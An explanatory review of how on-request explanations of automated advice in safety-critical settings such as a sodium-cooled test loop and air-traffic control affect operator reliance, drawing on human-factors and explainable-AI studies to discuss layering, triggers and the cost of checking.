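# Explanations on Request in Safety-Critical Automation, and How Checking Them Measures Operator Reliance

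## Operators, automated advice and explanations

An explanation on request gives the reasons for an automated recommendation only when the operator asks for them. The operator first sees just the recommendation, such as a fault diagnosis, and can either act on it at once or open the reasons and the data before deciding. Explanations on request matter most in safety-critical work such as running a nuclear plant, where a wrong decision can be dangerous and there is often little time to read.

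Suppose a control-room operator is watching a loop of liquid sodium, a coolant in some reactor designs, when an automated system reports that the temperature sensor at the hot outlet of a heat exchanger is faulty. The operator can accept the diagnosis with one click and disregard the sensor. Separate buttons open the reasons for the diagnosis and the readings from the sensors concerned. Accepting takes a second, while going through the reasons and readings might take several minutes, and the operator has other work waiting.

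A real system comes close to this. Dave, Nguyen and Vilim (2024), in *Integrating LLMs for Explainable Fault Diagnosis in Complex Systems*, describe a diagnostic assistant they built at Argonne National Laboratory and tested on a sodium test facility. The facility's operators added a false 10 °C to the output of one temperature sensor, TC 117. A program called PRO-AID compared the plant's sensor readings with equations that hold when everything works, such as the heat balance across the exchanger. The difference between the two sides of an equation is its residual. If a residual is further from zero than measurement noise would explain, at least one sensor or component in that equation has a fault. About a minute after the change, five residuals were outside the range of noise, and the pattern fitted a single fault, in TC 117. A language model, GPT-4, turned the result into prose and answered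 three kinds of query: what the fault was, any further question about it, and what a given sensor's data looked like.

The trial covered one deliberately introduced fault and did not measure how operators used the answers, so it does not show whether such an interface improves decisions. Interest in the idea is still considerable. *AutoGraph* (2025), a paper on automating procedures in digital nuclear control rooms, describes fault diagnosis as a core component of real-time decision support. *An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (2025) describes a system in which an operator can ask a language model whether it is safe to raise the power, and the software adds live plant data to the question.

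### Reasons and evidence

In the sodium example, one of the two extra buttons opens an explanation, which is information the system gives about why it made a recommendation or took an action. The other opens the underlying evidence, which is the raw data or documents that the operator can use to test the recommendation.

The Argonne trial shows why an operator might want both an explanation and sensor readings. All five active equations used both the temperature sensor TC 117 and the flow sensor FT 103, so the list of active residuals does not by itself single out TC 117. When asked why it had ruled out the other faults, the assistant replied that each would have activated a different set of residuals. This explanation is useful, but it is still the system's own account. If one of PRO-AID's equations modelled the plant poorly, the diagnosis could be wrong even if the assistant reported the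 reasoning faithfully. The operator could check the diagnosis against readings from TC 117 and neighbouring sensors.

An interface can label an explanation as data. In the trial, the sensor-data query returned the language model's interpretation of some statistics, without the raw values. For TC 119, a sensor that was working properly, the text described readings that were becoming less consistent over time, then concluded that the sensor was operating normally. The conclusion was correct, but an operator could not have confirmed it from that text. A plot of the temperature would have been more useful.

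A check is a logged instance of an operator opening either kind of material before deciding. Opening the residuals is a check on the explanation, and opening the temperature plot is one on the evidence.

### Trust, reliance and error

In the example, automation runs the plant from moment to moment, while the operator monitors it, sets its goals and steps in when something looks wrong. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, call this supervisory control. The operator must repeatedly decide how much of the automation's output to accept without checking.

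In *Trust in Automation*, Lee and See (2004) treat trust as an attitude, the belief that the automation will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is a behaviour, acting on the automation's output. An operator may distrust the diagnosis but accept it because three other alarms are sounding, or trust it but still open the readings because a procedure requires it. Trust does influence reliance. Lee and See argue that it does so particularly when complexity or an unanticipated situation prevents a complete understanding of the automation.

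Appropriate reliance means accepting correct advice and rejecting wrong advice. Over-reliance means accepting the automation's output when it is wrong. In the sodium loop, an operator would be over-relying if they dismissed TC 117 as faulty on the program's advice when the sodium really had become 10 °C hotter. Under-reliance means rejecting correct advice, for instance by adjusting the plant to suit a false temperature after the program had correctly identified the bad sensor. Older work often uses the terms "misuse" and "disuse". In *Humans and Automation* (1997), Parasuraman and Riley used "misuse" for over-reliance and linked it to monitoring failures and biased decisions. "Disuse" means rejecting what the automation can do.

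These categories simplify how operators behave. Lee and See describe reliance as simply engaging or disengaging automation, but concede that in reality it is often graded. An operator can accept the diagnosis provisionally and watch the neighbouring sensors for the next ten minutes, which a log of "accept" and "reject" clicks would not record.

Complacency and automation bias concern how an operator reached a decision. Operators are complacent when they check automation less than the situation warrants, and they show automation bias when they rely on automated advice instead of seeking and weighing information themselves. In their review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey describe the two as overlapping phenomena in which attention is central, and report both in experts as well as novices.

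Neither is the same as over-reliance. An operator who accepts a correct diagnosis without checking it has made the right decision but may still have been complacent. Over-reliance can also occur when an operator makes every check and still accepts a wrong diagnosis. Counting checks and counting wrong acceptances will therefore sometimes give different results for the same person, though both measures may be valid.

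The resulting errors take two forms. A commission error is following wrong automated advice, such as a message to disregard a healthy sensor. An omission error is missing a problem because the automation did not flag it. PRO-AID reports a fault only once a residual is statistically distinguishable from noise, so in the Argonne trial the reading was 10 °C too high for about a minute before the software reported anything. An operator who depended on the software alone would have missed the problem for that minute.

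Better explanations of diagnoses would do little to prevent omission errors. An explanation accompanies a recommendation, and when the automation has flagged nothing, there is usually no recommendation for the operator to ask about. Operators guard against these errors mostly by checking the plant's own data unprompted.

Two further terms, situation awareness and workload, describe the operator's condition during these events. Situation awareness is the operator's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. In the example, the operator would need to notice that TC 117 has jumped, understand that the sensor has failed and the sodium has not heated up, and foresee what will go wrong if a person or an automatic controller keeps using the reading. Workload is the demand that the operator's tasks place on limited attention and time. The second and third buttons involve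 a trade-off between the two, because opening the reasons may improve the operator's grasp of the fault but takes minutes of attention away from the rest of the plant.

### Real-time transparency and backward-looking explanation

Transparency is the degree to which a display lets the operator see, without asking, what the automation is doing, why, and what it expects to happen. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a US National Academies committee's review of research on people working with AI, written largely with military operations in mind, divides transparency into two components. Display transparency gives the operator a real-time understanding of the AI system's actions, as part of situation awareness. Explainability is "backward-looking" and lets the operator understand how and why the system arrived at a past action or recommendation.

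For the sodium loop, display transparency might be a panel showing which residuals are currently active, which sensors the program is using and its confidence level. Explainability would mean answering why the program had ruled out the other faults.

The committee expected that when events move fast, decisions would depend primarily on display transparency, and explanations would mainly improve the operator's mental model, which is a working picture of how the system behaves and where it is likely to fail. An extensive explanation takes time and attention that a busy operator can rarely spare, so it has to wait until the workload drops, often for a review after the event. What the operator learns then improves situation awareness on later occasions. For example, someone who finds out after a shift that PRO-AID identifies a fault by its pattern of residuals will know to ask next time which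 residuals stayed normal. The committee allowed that explanations may also directly affect the decision when there is enough time to read and think.

The explanation is backward-looking in that it covers what the machine has already concluded, but the operator may still have a decision to make. The committee's text allows for this when it mentions explaining a recommended course of action before anyone decides on it. A footnote adds that people sometimes request explanations to check the explainer's reasoning, as a teacher does with a student. An operator who opens the explanation before accepting a diagnosis is doing much the same. So the committee's view does not rule out explanations on request as a safeguard, but it does imply that they will be a weak one when the operator has only seconds.

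The committee offered this view as its opinion. The National Academies report also records a disagreement over when to provide transparency. Some researchers argue that systems that keep learning need more real-time transparency, because the operator's mental model will keep falling out of date. Others doubt that a person in a demanding military setting can attend to real-time information, and would instead provide transparency in training and briefings beforehand or debriefings afterwards. The committee also called for research on whether the system should present such information continuously, in sequence or on demand.

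The same report also cites studies in which explanations raised trust, at the risk of over-reliance, even when they gave people no meaningful new information. A reassuring paragraph under the fault message could make operators more likely to accept a wrong diagnosis.

### Progressive disclosure

The two buttons in the sodium example are a case of progressive disclosure, which means showing essential information first and further detail only when the user asks or a set condition is met. Designers of office software were using the term by the early 1980s. Xerox introduced the Star, a workstation for business professionals, in April 1981, and a year later its designers explained their principles in Byte (1982). Their example was the property sheet, a form that appeared when the user selected an object and pressed a key, and that listed only the settings relevant to that object. *The Xerox Star*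 (1989), a retrospective in IEEE Computer by several of the designers, describes the purpose as sparing users too many choices and too much output, much of it irrelevant to their task. The page-layout sheet, for instance, did not need to show the settings for running headers until the user specified that the document would have them. Although they hid some settings, the designers held that the state of the system should always be visible on the screen.

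Springer and Whittaker (2018), in *Progressive Disclosure*, proposed extending the principle to explanations of algorithms, giving users more detail each time they ask. They based the proposal on their studies of a program that rated the mood of a piece of writing. They did not test the layered design, and they noted that errors in their setting had only minor consequences for users.

Hiding reasons is riskier than hiding settings. A writer who never opens the sheet for running headers loses nothing if the document has none, but an operator who never opens the reasons for a diagnosis may miss the one fact that would have shown it to be wrong. In his 2026 essay *Progressive Disclosure*, the usability specialist Jakob Nielsen keeps the Star's approach for AI answers, with the verdict first and the reasoning behind a control, but insists that designers never hide risks, alarms or anything else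 critical to the decision. The rule is sensible but hard to apply to explanations. The reasons are background detail when the diagnosis is right but may be the most important information available when it is wrong, and the operator cannot tell which is the case without looking. Confidence levels raise the same difficulty. Nielsen would show an answer's error bars only on request, using the example of advice on redesigning a website, whereas the National Academies committee counts confidence in the system's output as a significant part of situation awareness.

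Hiding explanations until the operator asks for them may leave more attention for the plant and the live display, but it may also lead operators to accept wrong advice without examining it. The balance between benefit and harm could well differ between a fault that allows an hour for thought and one that allows ten seconds.

Operators have to act to see an explanation, so software can log who opened what and when, but these records can be hard to interpret. Suppose the log for the sodium loop shows that an operator accepted the advice after two seconds without opening anything. The operator may have been complacent, or may already have known the reasons from watching TC 117 drift on another screen. If the log shows that the reasons were open for forty seconds, the text was on the screen, but the operator may not have read or understood it. What the operator opened also matters. Much of the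 best evidence on checking comes from experiments in which people opened raw system data or source documents, and those findings may not hold for explanations that the machine wrote.

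## How explanations are layered and opened

A log may show that the reasons for a diagnosis were open for forty seconds. The operator may have chosen to open them by pressing a button, or the software may have opened them because an alarm had sounded. In the second case, the entry shows only that the text was on the screen. To interpret the log, an analyst needs to know what the operator always sees, what each deeper layer contains, what opens a layer, how long it stays open and what the software records.

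### Parts of a layered interface

In the sodium example, the top layer holds the diagnosis and its three buttons. The buttons for the reasons and the readings are useful even when nobody presses them, because people cannot ask about automation unless they know it is acting, and the buttons show the operator that there is something to look at.

The Boeing 737 MAX is an extreme case. Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, a report for Idaho National Laboratory, describe its MCAS software, which pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor reading suggested it was too high. Faulty sensors set MCAS off on Lion Air flight 610 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, and both aircraft crashed. The cockpit gave the pilots no way to tell that MCAS was active, and Boeing had left it out of the crew manual and the training for pilots moving to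 the new model. Electronic stability control in cars, by contrast, works silently and saves thousands of lives a year, and Skraaning and colleagues expect that displaying all the workings of advanced automation would overload operators. But where a person may have to step in, the top layer should at least show that the automation is acting.

Below the top layer, it helps to have separate controls for opening the explanation and the underlying evidence. If one button opens both the program's reasons and the sensor plots, the log cannot show which one the operator consulted.

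An open layer takes up space and attention, and its contents can go out of date. Reasons the software worked out at 10:02 may no longer fit the state of the plant at 10:06. The designer can freeze the text with a time stamp, which preserves the basis for the original diagnosis, or update it, which shows whether the diagnosis still holds. The designer also has to decide what closes the layer. A timer may close it while the operator is still reading, but without one, a layer left open by mistake for ten minutes looks the same in the log as one the operator read for ten minutes.

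A useful record includes which layer opened, what opened it, what it displayed, when it opened and closed, and when the operator decided. Only openings by the operator count as checks, so the log should keep openings by the software separate.

### Sorting information into levels

The best-known scheme for deciding what an operator needs to see is the Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, developed it at the US Army Research Laboratory for people who supervise robots and other automated agents. They started from the engineer Mica Endsley's division of situation awareness into perception, comprehension and projection. The SAT model has three corresponding levels of information about the automation:

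- Level 1 covers its current state, goals and proposed actions.
- Level 2 covers its reasoning, including the constraints it took into account.
- Level 3 covers the outcomes it predicts, their likelihood and the uncertainty in the prediction.

For the sodium loop, level 1 would include the advice to disregard TC 117, and level 2 would include the pattern of residuals behind that advice. Level 3 might be a forecast of how the plant will behave if the operator follows the advice.

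The levels sort information by subject, but a designer still has to decide what to hide. Chen and colleagues describe the levels as different aspects of transparency, which an operator need not go through in order. They suggest that the proposed action and projected outcome may be enough when time is short. An interface based on this suggestion would always show levels 1 and 3 and put the reasoning behind a button. Chen and colleagues also did not expect more transparency always to increase trust, which should fall if the extra information reveals that the automation is unreliable.

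Skraaning and colleagues criticise SAT by name. They repeat objections from their earlier report, in which they called the model's conceptual foundations weak, its content and structure ambiguous, its scope too broad and its early experimental support unconvincing. They also summarised the experiments that had tested the model by 2020. Performance sometimes improved as the model predicts, but not always. The workload results were mostly weak or not statistically significant, and the few results on situation awareness showed small effects or none. Part of the difficulty was that researchers, even within the laboratory that developed the model, had put different things in the same level.

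These differences were large in the studies covered by *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group. All five studies, some of which used SAT explicitly, began with a basic display and then added the agent's reasoning. After that, one study added a forecast of resource use, another added uncertainty about the recommendation, and a third added the age of an intelligence report. Adding the reasoning generally improved operators' decisions, but in some studies adding further information made them worse. In the study with the clearest figures, people directing unmanned vehicles correctly accepted the agent's plan 87% of the time when they saw its reasoning, 11 percentage points more than without it. Adding uncertainty raised the figure only to 89%.

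These experiments provide limited evidence about layering. The richer displays typically kept everything in the simpler ones, so none of the five, as Bhaskara describes them, tested levels 1 and 3 without level 2, the combination Chen and colleagues suggested for urgent decisions. Participants also saw the extra information without asking for it, so the results do not show what happens when they have to open it.

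The model's developers view the evidence more favourably. In *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency For Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness*, they report that operators' performance consistently improved as agents became more transparent, and that operators found transparent agents more trustworthy. Their 2018 paper, *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency And Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness*, which predates the Idaho report, expands the model to two-way transparency between people and automated teammates. On the present evidence, SAT is a useful checklist of what an operator might want to know, but it gives little support for any particular arrangement of layers.

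### What users assumed when detail was hidden

When an interface doesn't show how it reached a result, users may guess. Springer and Whittaker found this in two studies of the E-meter, their program for rating the mood of a piece of writing. The program used a list of 600 words, each with a positive or negative weight, and calculated a rating from the listed words that the user typed. One version showed only a gauge with the overall rating, while the other also coloured each word by its weight.

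For the first study, they recruited 100 people online and kept 74, excluding the rest based on their written answers. Each participant used both versions. Beforehand, participants expected the detailed version to be slightly more accurate. Afterwards, they split 37 to 37 on which they would rather use again, and their trust in the two did not differ reliably. Thirteen complained that the colours were distracting, although scores on a standard workload questionnaire showed no difference between the versions.

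Of the 37 who preferred the gauge, 24% said they did so because it took the overall context of their writing into account, but both versions ran the same word-by-word calculation. These users credited the gauge with an ability it lacked because they could not see how it worked. A control-room operator could similarly assume that a diagnosis had drawn on every sensor in the loop when it had used only a few. The gauge also hid individual mistakes that the detailed version revealed. One participant turned against the detailed version because it had marked "isolated", the word that expressed the most negative thought in the passage, as unimportant.

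In the second study, Springer and Whittaker interviewed 12 students. Six saw the coloured words as they typed, and the other six saw them only after finishing and pressing a button labelled "How was this rating calculated?" Two interviews had no audio recording, so the analysis covers ten.

The detail also confused some users, since correct detail can make a correct result look wrong. Four users thought that the gauge and the colours disagreed, some of them because they took the rating to be a simple ratio of positive to negative words. One strong word, such as "angry", could outweigh several mild ones. Others objected that the program gave the word "I" a slightly negative weight, although published research links frequent use of "I" with low mood.

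One student who had pressed the button tried to press it again, hoping for a fuller explanation. Springer and Whittaker based their proposal for layered explanations on that attempt. In their design, the first press would show a one-sentence summary of the method, the second the few most important words, and the third the remaining words. Further presses might describe the training data or the model.

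In a doctoral dissertation, *Accurate, Fair, and Explainable*, Springer (2019) reported a further comparison in which 41 people each used only one version. Those who saw just the gauge judged its accuracy almost entirely by whether it agreed with their own view of their writing, and the correlation between disagreement and perceived accuracy was −0.90. Among those who saw the coloured words, the correlation was −0.18 and not statistically significant. The colours made the program seem more accurate to people who disagreed with the gauge and less accurate to people who agreed with it.

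In a longer 2020 journal paper covering four E-meter studies, Springer and Whittaker again suggested that users may benefit from simplified feedback at first, partly because it hides possible errors. That may be reasonable for a program that rates moods, but it is risky in safety-critical work. The original two studies did not involve safety-critical tasks or measure whether people relied on wrong advice. E-meter users could also check the rating against their own feelings, whereas a plant operator often has no independent way to check a diagnosis.

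### What opens a layer

The simplest trigger is a request. An operator who wants to know more about a recommendation presses a button, and the software opens the next layer and logs the press. Operators who already know the reasons lose no time, and the log shows when an operator chose to look. But the operator has to feel some doubt first, and a wrong diagnosis that looks plausible may raise none.

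Typed or spoken questions let the operator ask for something more specific, but the question may contain a mistake. *Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces for Trust and Situation Awareness* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel, 2024) reports a test of LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, on five driving scenes. The model seemed to explain the car's actions correctly when the question was accurate, but failed when the question was misleading, such as asking why a car was turning left when it was turning right. Newer models may do better, but a designer would still need to test for this, because an operator who has misread a display could otherwise receive a fluent explanation of something the plant is not doing.

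In a fixed sequence, the software opens layers in a set order or at set points, whatever the operator is doing. In another E-meter experiment, with 53 people, Springer displayed the coloured words when each person was a third of the way through the writing, two thirds of the way through and almost finished. Everyone sees the material, which suits training and briefings. *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?* (2026), a study of 32 people judging a real-estate recommender, supported revealing detailed explanations in steps. Timing is difficult in live operations because a plant fault has no clear one-third point, and a scheduled explanation may appear just as another alarm needs attention. Experts also have to go through the same sequence as novices.

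With an event trigger, the software opens the layer when it detects a condition such as an alarm, low confidence or an unusual action. Continuous explanations can overload drivers and distract them from the road. Drawing on earlier research on partly automated cars, Atakishiyev and colleagues suggest alerting drivers when the automated mode starts, when driving conditions change substantially, when the car signals the driver to take over and when a sensor fails. They also cite a study in which drivers preferred to hear the explanation just before the car acted rather than afterwards.

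Event triggers fail when the software cannot detect the event. A rule that opens the reasons when confidence is low does nothing if the system is wrong but reports high confidence. On the two 737 MAX flights, MCAS acted on a faulty reading as though it were correct, so a rule based on sensor failure would have helped only if other software had detected the failure. Making a trigger more sensitive catches more problems but interrupts the operator more often. A serious fault may also meet more than one condition at once and open several explanations when the operator is busiest.

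Software can also try to infer from a person's behaviour that they need an explanation. Deters, Reinhardt and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Explanation Needs*, asked 66 people about three programs they had recently used, including when they had needed an explanation, what they did at the time and how they felt. The researchers turned the answers into a catalogue of 17 behavioural signs, 8 system events and 14 emotions or physical reactions. More than half of the behaviours they described were interruptions to a task. The most common sign, with 44 mentions, was moving back and forth through the program as if searching for something.

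How useful the signs are seems to depend on what the person needs to know. In about 90% of the 35 cases where participants wanted an explanation of the system's behaviour, they also described an action or event that software could have detected. When they lacked knowledge of the subject itself, the figure was below 30%, though there were only 15 such cases. Software might therefore have little to detect when an operator does not understand what a heat balance is.

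Inactivity is an especially ambiguous sign. An operator who has touched nothing for thirty seconds may be confused, but may also be reading, talking on the phone, watching the plant on another screen or trusting the automation to cope. None of the 35 cases about system behaviour involved inactivity. Repeated clicks are almost as ambiguous. Someone who keeps clicking an unresponsive part of the screen may be puzzled by the advice or annoyed by a slow computer, and Deters and colleagues interpret such clicks as impatience or frustration.

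Better thresholds would not solve the whole problem. Participants described only moments when they had needed an explanation, so the survey cannot show how often people behave the same way when they don't need one. A designer would need to know how often this happens to estimate how many unwanted explanations the software would open. Participants also could not report the times they had accepted a wrong result without noticing the error. An operator who is over-relying on a diagnosis may just click "accept" and show no sign of difficulty. Deters and colleagues present the catalogue as a first step and have not tested how well the signs work in practice.

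The strictest trigger is a compulsory view, where the software will not accept the operator's decision until the explanation layer has been opened. In Springer's 53-person experiment, participants similarly could not go on writing until they pressed a button to dismiss the coloured words, and the program timed how long they looked. They looked for longer when the rating was further from their own view, but for less time as the displays were repeated. Compulsory viewing does not ensure that anyone reads the explanation, and in an emergency the delay could do harm. It also makes the log less informative, because careful and careless operators will open the explanation the same number of times. The analyst can then compare only how long they looked and what they did next.

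### A conflict advisory in three layers

An air-traffic example shows how these choices fit together. Suppose two airliners, A and B, are cruising at 35,000 feet on crossing tracks. An advisory system predicts that in six minutes they will pass 3 nautical miles apart, which is less than the 5-mile minimum the controller must maintain. It recommends turning A 10 degrees right so that it passes behind B, which would increase the distance to 8 miles. A third aircraft, C, is climbing through 29,000 feet nearby.

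Because the decision is fairly urgent, the design below follows Chen and colleagues' suggestion and keeps the action and its projected outcome in view. The reasoning is one layer down, and the evidence is below that.

| Layer | What the controller sees | What opens it | What the log records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Advisory | Turn A right 10 degrees; 3 miles apart without the turn, 8 with it; six minutes left; buttons for reasons and data | Appears as soon as the system predicts a conflict | Time of display, the controller's decision and its time |
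| 2. Reasons | Why the system chose this turn over a climb or a turn by B; its assumption that C will level off at 33,000 feet | The controller's request, or the software if C climbs above 33,000 feet | What opened it, the text displayed, opening and closing times |
| 3. Underlying evidence | Radar tracks and altitudes for all three aircraft; the clearances (permitted routes and heights) on file | The controller's request | Each item opened, with times |

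The second and third layers open beside the radar picture so that they do not cover traffic. They stay open until the controller closes them or the advisory lapses, and a warning label appears if the text no longer matches the latest prediction.

Now suppose the controller has just cleared C by radio to climb to 35,000 feet but has not yet entered the change in the computer. Turning A to the right would send it towards C. Nothing in the first layer looks wrong, because the turn would put 8 miles between A and B. The false assumption about C is in the second layer. A controller who opens that layer may remember the radio call and reject the advice, while one who accepts the advice without opening it may miss the danger.

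The third layer is of limited help because the list of clearances lacks the same update, so it appears to confirm that C will stop at 33,000 feet. The radar will eventually show C passing that altitude, but if C is climbing at 1,500 feet a minute, this will take nearly three minutes. The event trigger would open the reasons only then, and by that time the controller may already have turned A.

The designer could avoid this by moving the assumption about C into the first layer. The controller would then have one more item to read on each advisory, and trials would have to establish how much information controllers can use. But a real advisory may rest on many assumptions, and the designer cannot know in advance which one will be wrong.

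If the software opens the reasons when C passes 33,000 feet, the log should not count that as a check. If the controller then opens C's radar track before deciding what to do, the log should record a check of the underlying evidence.

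## Why operators open or skip an explanation

The controller in the air-traffic example could have caught the false assumption about aircraft C by opening the reasons for the advisory. But a good system is usually right, so a controller who opened the reasons every time would mostly be checking correct advice. Whether a check makes sense depends on how long it takes and what it is likely to prevent.

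### What a check is worth

A simple model combines these considerations. Let p be the chance that the advice is wrong, d the chance that a check reveals the error if there is one, and L the loss the operator avoids by catching it. On average, a check then saves p × d × L. If C is the cost of the check, in the same units as L, checking pays when

C < p × d × L

Suppose, for illustration, that the program's diagnoses in the sodium loop are wrong 2% of the time, that checking the sensor readings exposes 70% of the wrong ones, and that acting on a wrong one wastes 600 seconds of work. A check then saves an average of 0.02 × 0.7 × 600, or 8.4 seconds, so an operator who can bring up the readings and judge them in five seconds should do so. If a better version of the program is wrong only 0.5% of the time, the check saves an average of only 2.1 seconds, and the operator should stop making it because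 it takes longer than that.

Checking less can therefore be rational, even though it makes over-reliance look worse. In a thousand diagnoses, an operator who checks every one from the older program sees 20 wrong ones and accepts 6, while an operator who checks none from the newer program sees 5 wrong ones and accepts all 5. The proportion of wrong diagnoses accepted rises from 30% to 100%, but the number accepted falls by one, and the operator saves well over an hour of checking.

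Operators have more reason to check an explanation when a wrong decision would waste more time. At an error rate of 2%, a thorough three-minute check is worthwhile only if a wrong decision would waste more than about three and a half hours. At 0.5%, the threshold rises to over 14 hours. An unnecessary plant shutdown could easily waste that much time, so the same operator may be right to skip the check for a minor sensor fault but wrong to skip it for advice to shut down.

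The explanation and the underlying evidence will usually differ in how long they take to check (C) and what share of errors they expose (d). Suppose the program's reasons take four seconds to read but expose only 20% of errors, because they repeat whatever the program got wrong. If the program errs 2% of the time and each missed error loses 600 seconds, reading the reasons saves 2.4 seconds on average, which is less than the time it takes. Checking the underlying readings takes eight seconds but exposes 70% of errors, which saves 8.4 seconds on average. The operator should therefore skip the reasons and check the readings.

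The model leaves out learning, so a check that finds no error counts only as wasted effort. But an operator who has looked at the residuals behind twenty correct diagnoses will probably recognise an odd pattern sooner, which makes later checks quicker and more effective. Checks also give the operator some idea of how often the program is wrong, and people who have seen automation fail may check it more.

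The calculation also assumes that checking never does harm. In Springer and Whittaker's E-meter studies, correct detail sometimes made a correct result look wrong, and an operator could reject a good diagnosis for the same reason. Suppose this happens in 1% of checks on correct advice and each wrongful rejection also loses 600 seconds. The average loss is then about 5.9 seconds per check, which reduces the benefit at the 2% error rate from 8.4 seconds to 2.5. At a 0.5% error rate, the loss is greater than the benefit, so the operator would do better not to check even if checking took no time.

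C and p also vary. Five seconds of attention are harder to spare when three alarms are sounding, and a program with an average error rate of 2% may still get one type of fault wrong most of the time. A confidence level gives the operator some evidence about the individual case. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* reports an online fact-checking experiment in which people put in less effort when the AI's prediction was confident. That is sensible if confident predictions are wrong less often, but otherwise the display discourages checking in some cases that need it.

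### Judging whether an operator checks too little

Moray and Inagaki argued in 2000 that if complacency means checking less than the situation warrants, a researcher has to work out the optimal rate of checking, then show that the operator fell below it. A missed failure alone does not prove complacency, because an operator with several tasks must look away from each of them some of the time and will occasionally miss a failure even when dividing attention perfectly.

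The argument also affects who gets the blame. *Complacency*, an article by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, quotes Moray and Inagaki's objection that calling operators complacent blames them for behaviour that poor system design may have caused. In the sodium example, if the readings take forty seconds to find because they are on another system, an operator who skips them may be responding reasonably to a bad interface.

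Bagheri and Jamieson (2004), in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, tried to calculate the best way to divide attention in a flight simulation with several tasks, one of them automated. Their model assigned a penalty to each way of dividing attention, and they applied it to data from earlier experiments. Participants with constant, highly reliable automation monitored it in a way that carried a higher penalty, which could look like complacency. But their monitoring became more efficient over time, and Bagheri and Jamieson considered this inconsistent with the idea that complacency caused their poor overall performance.

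In Bagheri and Jamieson's model, the optimal strategy was the same regardless of how reliable the automation was, whereas in the simple model above, a check loses value as the automation improves. Whether an operator counts as complacent therefore depends a good deal on how the modeller represents the task and the disadvantages of each choice. Evidence that operators checked reliable automation less often is not enough to show that they checked it too little.

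Operators also have to act on their own estimates of p and L, which may be poor. In a 2012 conference paper that Aerossurance summarises, Gemma Innes-Jones of LR Scandpower proposed replacing the label "complacency" with two possible explanations: the person did not perceive the risk, or perceived it and accepted it. The distinction is useful because better information about the automation's failures may help an operator who underestimates the risk, but is unlikely to change the behaviour of one who understands it and thinks the check takes too long.

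As an example of misjudged risk, the article describes a team of track workers near Doncaster who had a near miss with a train in May 2015 while walking back from a site without having the line closed. They had made the same walk earlier that day without incident and assumed it would be safe again. One uneventful walk is very weak evidence about a rare danger, and a run of correct diagnoses can mislead an operator in the same way. A program that is wrong 2% of the time still has a 36% chance of getting fifty diagnoses in a row right.

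### Effort and reward in the maze experiments

People rarely do this arithmetic explicitly, but Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh effort against benefit in a similar way. In their account, a person can solve the problem alone, verify the AI's answer or accept it. Accepting takes almost no effort, so people choose it unless another option offers enough benefit to justify the extra work. Over-reliance is then a strategic choice that a designer can influence, rather than an inevitable result of cognitive bias.

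The account also suggests why many earlier experiments found that explanations did not reduce over-reliance. If an AI answers a question about a passage and gives its reasons in prose, reading the reasons may take as much effort as reading the passage, in which case the explanation saves the reader no effort.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the account with 731 online participants in five studies, most of which asked them to solve mazes. Each maze had four possible exits, and a simulated AI suggested one. The suggestion was normally right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% people scored without help in pilot tests. Some participants also saw an explanation, a highlighted path from the start to the suggested exit. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall. The researchers measured over-reliance as the percentage of wrong suggestions that participants accepted, which would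 be 25% if they guessed at random.

The first study, with 340 participants, varied the size of the maze. The highlighted path reduced over-reliance on grids of 50 by 50 squares but made no clear difference on grids of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25. Small mazes were easy to solve without help, but in a large one it was much easier to check a marked path for walls than to search for the exit.

In the second study, the researchers gave a new group of 170 people the same kind of path written out in words ("left, up, right" and so on) beside the maze. The directions described the path as fully as highlighting did, but took more work to follow. These participants over-relied more than those who saw the highlighted path, on both medium and large mazes. An exploratory analysis found no difference between the written directions and no explanation.

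A third, exploratory study made the AI's mistakes more obvious. For 16 people, the highlighted path stopped where it hit a wall. For another 15, it continued in blue on the far side. The second group's average rate of over-reliance was zero, though the sample was very small.

In the fourth study, 114 participants each earned one cent for every large maze they got right in one half of the session and fifty cents in the other. They accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the bonus was higher. The fifth study estimated how much money 76 people thought different explanations were worth. They valued an explanation more when it was easier to understand or when the maze was harder.

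These results fit the simple model fairly well. The highlighted path reduced the effort of verifying a suggestion, the blue section made an error easier to detect, and the larger bonus increased the loss from accepting an error. But the software always displayed the explanation, so participants never had to decide whether to open it. The researchers had no record of checks and inferred how much participants verified from the wrong suggestions they accepted.

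The mazes also made verification unusually easy. The explanation lay on top of the evidence, so a participant could see the path and the wall together, and every wrong suggestion had a visible flaw in its explanation. In the sodium loop, an error in one of the program's equations might leave no visible flaw in the explanation, and making the reasons easier to read would not make the error easier to find.

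Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier study of "cognitive forcing functions", which force people to engage, for example by making them wait before they receive an explanation. These measures led people to accept fewer wrong predictions, but also fewer correct ones. A control room that copied them might reduce some over-reliance but lead operators to reject more good advice.

### The cost of reaching the evidence

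Checking takes effort, both to get to the information and to read it. Two experiments with online participants and written sources suggest that the effort of getting to the information can greatly affect whether people check, although neither experiment varied that effort directly.

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people eight factual questions that most could not answer from memory. Each question came with a response from a fictional language model called Theta, whose answers were wrong half the time. Four of the eight responses included links to external web pages as evidence. Participants clicked at least one link in 22% to 28% of these responses, depending on whether the answer was correct and whether it came with an explanation. Habits differed widely between participants, as 189 never clicked a link and 45 did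 so every time they could.

Participants spent longer on a question when they opened a source, averaging 2.11 minutes compared with 1.08 minutes when sources were available but they opened none. They also gave the correct final answer more often, 60% of the time compared with 49%. When Theta was wrong, these rates were 37% and 24%, so participants who had opened a source still accepted the wrong answer more often than not. Participants chose whether to open a source, and those who did may have been more careful anyway, so the comparison cannot show how much the sources themselves helped.

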